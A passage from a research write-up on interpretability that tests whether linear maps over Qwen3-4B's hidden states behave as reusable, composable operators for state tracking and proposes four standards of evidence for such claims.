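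Yang also refitted the maps after adding data originally used to choose their settings. The one-step error fell from 0.52 to 0.47, which would have met the threshold of 0.50 set in advance. The error for chained maps fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. Whether the maps meet the threshold for single actions therefore depends on whether the added data is included, but they fail to compose either way.

### Why do earlier layers fit better?

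The same maps fit better at layers where the state has no detectable effect on the answer:

| Layer | Effect of replacing the state on the answer's score | One-step error | Two-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 28 | 2.33 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 36 | 4.41 | 0.55 | not tested |

Early vectors may be easier to predict. At layer 4, nearly all their variation lies along a single direction, so a map can predict most of it by getting that one direction right. Information about the container's state may also not have reached the last token by that layer. When the last colour word in the prompt differed from the current state, a probe at layer 4 identified the state only 24–27% of the time, barely better than with shuffled labels.

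This would also explain why the interventions at layer 4 had no effect. They changed only the last token's vector, and attention could still bring in the state from earlier tokens over the remaining 32 layers. The box experiments also suggest that models gather the state late. But it isn't clear what the map at layer 4 captures. It could be tracking recent words, but a map fitted to the average embedding of the last 16 tokens didn't perform well enough to account for its results. Adding 64 neutral tokens before the question raised the error from 0.30 to 0.43.

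### Could the test detect a real operator?

A strict test might fail even if the right operators existed. Yang therefore built artificial vectors in which they did, using the 120 possible orders of five objects. Each order is a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and swapping two objects is exactly linear. With only three objects, for example, this matrix swaps the first two:

[[0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

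Applying a swap twice restores the original order. Yang added seven numbers that stood for context, rotated everything into a space of 64 dimensions, and fitted the maps on 80 of the 120 orders. On the other 40, the errors for one swap, two swaps and undoing a swap were all below one ten-millionth. The method finds operators that exist, so a fault in the procedure can't explain its failure on Qwen.

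Yang then distorted the artificial vectors. Bending the space slightly left the errors near 0.01. Rotating the coordinates of the held-out orders, so that the same swap needed a different matrix for them, raised the errors to 0.81 for one swap and 1.05 for two. A decoder still identified every order correctly, so an operator can fail completely to transfer even when decoding is perfect. The distortions made the test fail in 23 of 30 cases, one short of the 24 that Yang had required in advance, so this check doesn't guarantee that the test would catch every kind of false operator.

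Fitting maps to the same containers used for testing lowered the error only from 0.47 to 0.42, so Qwen probably doesn't have orderly maps that merely differ from one container to another, as they do in the rotated case.

Learning the task doesn't guarantee such maps either. Yang trained small transformers that learned to track the order of five objects. Affine maps fitted to their vectors had an error of 0.26 for orders used in the fitting and 0.79 for others. Always predicting the average vector would give an error of about 1. Chaining two maps gave an error of 0.84, which fell to 0.54 when the second map received the network's real intermediate vector instead of the first map's output. Part of the error in chaining therefore comes from the first map's mistakes.

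### Four standards of evidence

Yang argues that claims about internal operators need several kinds of evidence, and that none of them can stand in for another. Four standards come out of these tests, each of which needs its own comparison:

| Standard | What researchers have to show | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts the property on held-out data | Shuffled labels, or the same probe on input embeddings |
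| Used | Changing the property in the vector changes the output | A similar change that shouldn't affect the answer |
| Transferable | The operator predicts the model's own vectors for cases left out of the fitting | No change, or a mean difference vector |
| Composable | Two operators in turn give the vector that the model computes after both changes | One operator fitted to both changes, and the last operator alone |

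Meeting one of these standards doesn't imply meeting another. Layer 4 of Qwen3-4B meets Yang's threshold for transfer, but there is no sign that the output depends on the vector. Under the original fit, layer 28 misses the threshold, but there is evidence that the output depends on the vector. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, the current value could be decoded even when the model answered with an old one. Relation operators transfer to new subjects and support edits, but they haven't been tested for composition.

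An operator would qualify as a "causally faithful reusable operator", the term Yang proposes, only if it met all four standards on the same vectors, in a model that can do the task. Even then, the model itself might not carry out that operation, because the vectors before and after an action come from separate prompts, as do the vectors for plain and negated sentences.

The negative result also covers only one language model, four of its layers and the vector at the last token, and nearly all the maps were affine. Yang planned to test whether one action's map could undo another's, but dropped the test because the prompts produced the intended behaviour only 49% of the time, below the required 80%.

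Operators that act across several tokens, or on stored keys and values, remain untested. The swap experiments suggest that these operators are worth testing, since a fixed step could redirect Gemma's attention from one box's object to another's. If the text swaps R with S and then S with T, one could apply the two redirections in order and check whether attention ends up on the right object. Oh and Demberg studied only a single swap, and Wu and Shomali leave open whether their records compose.
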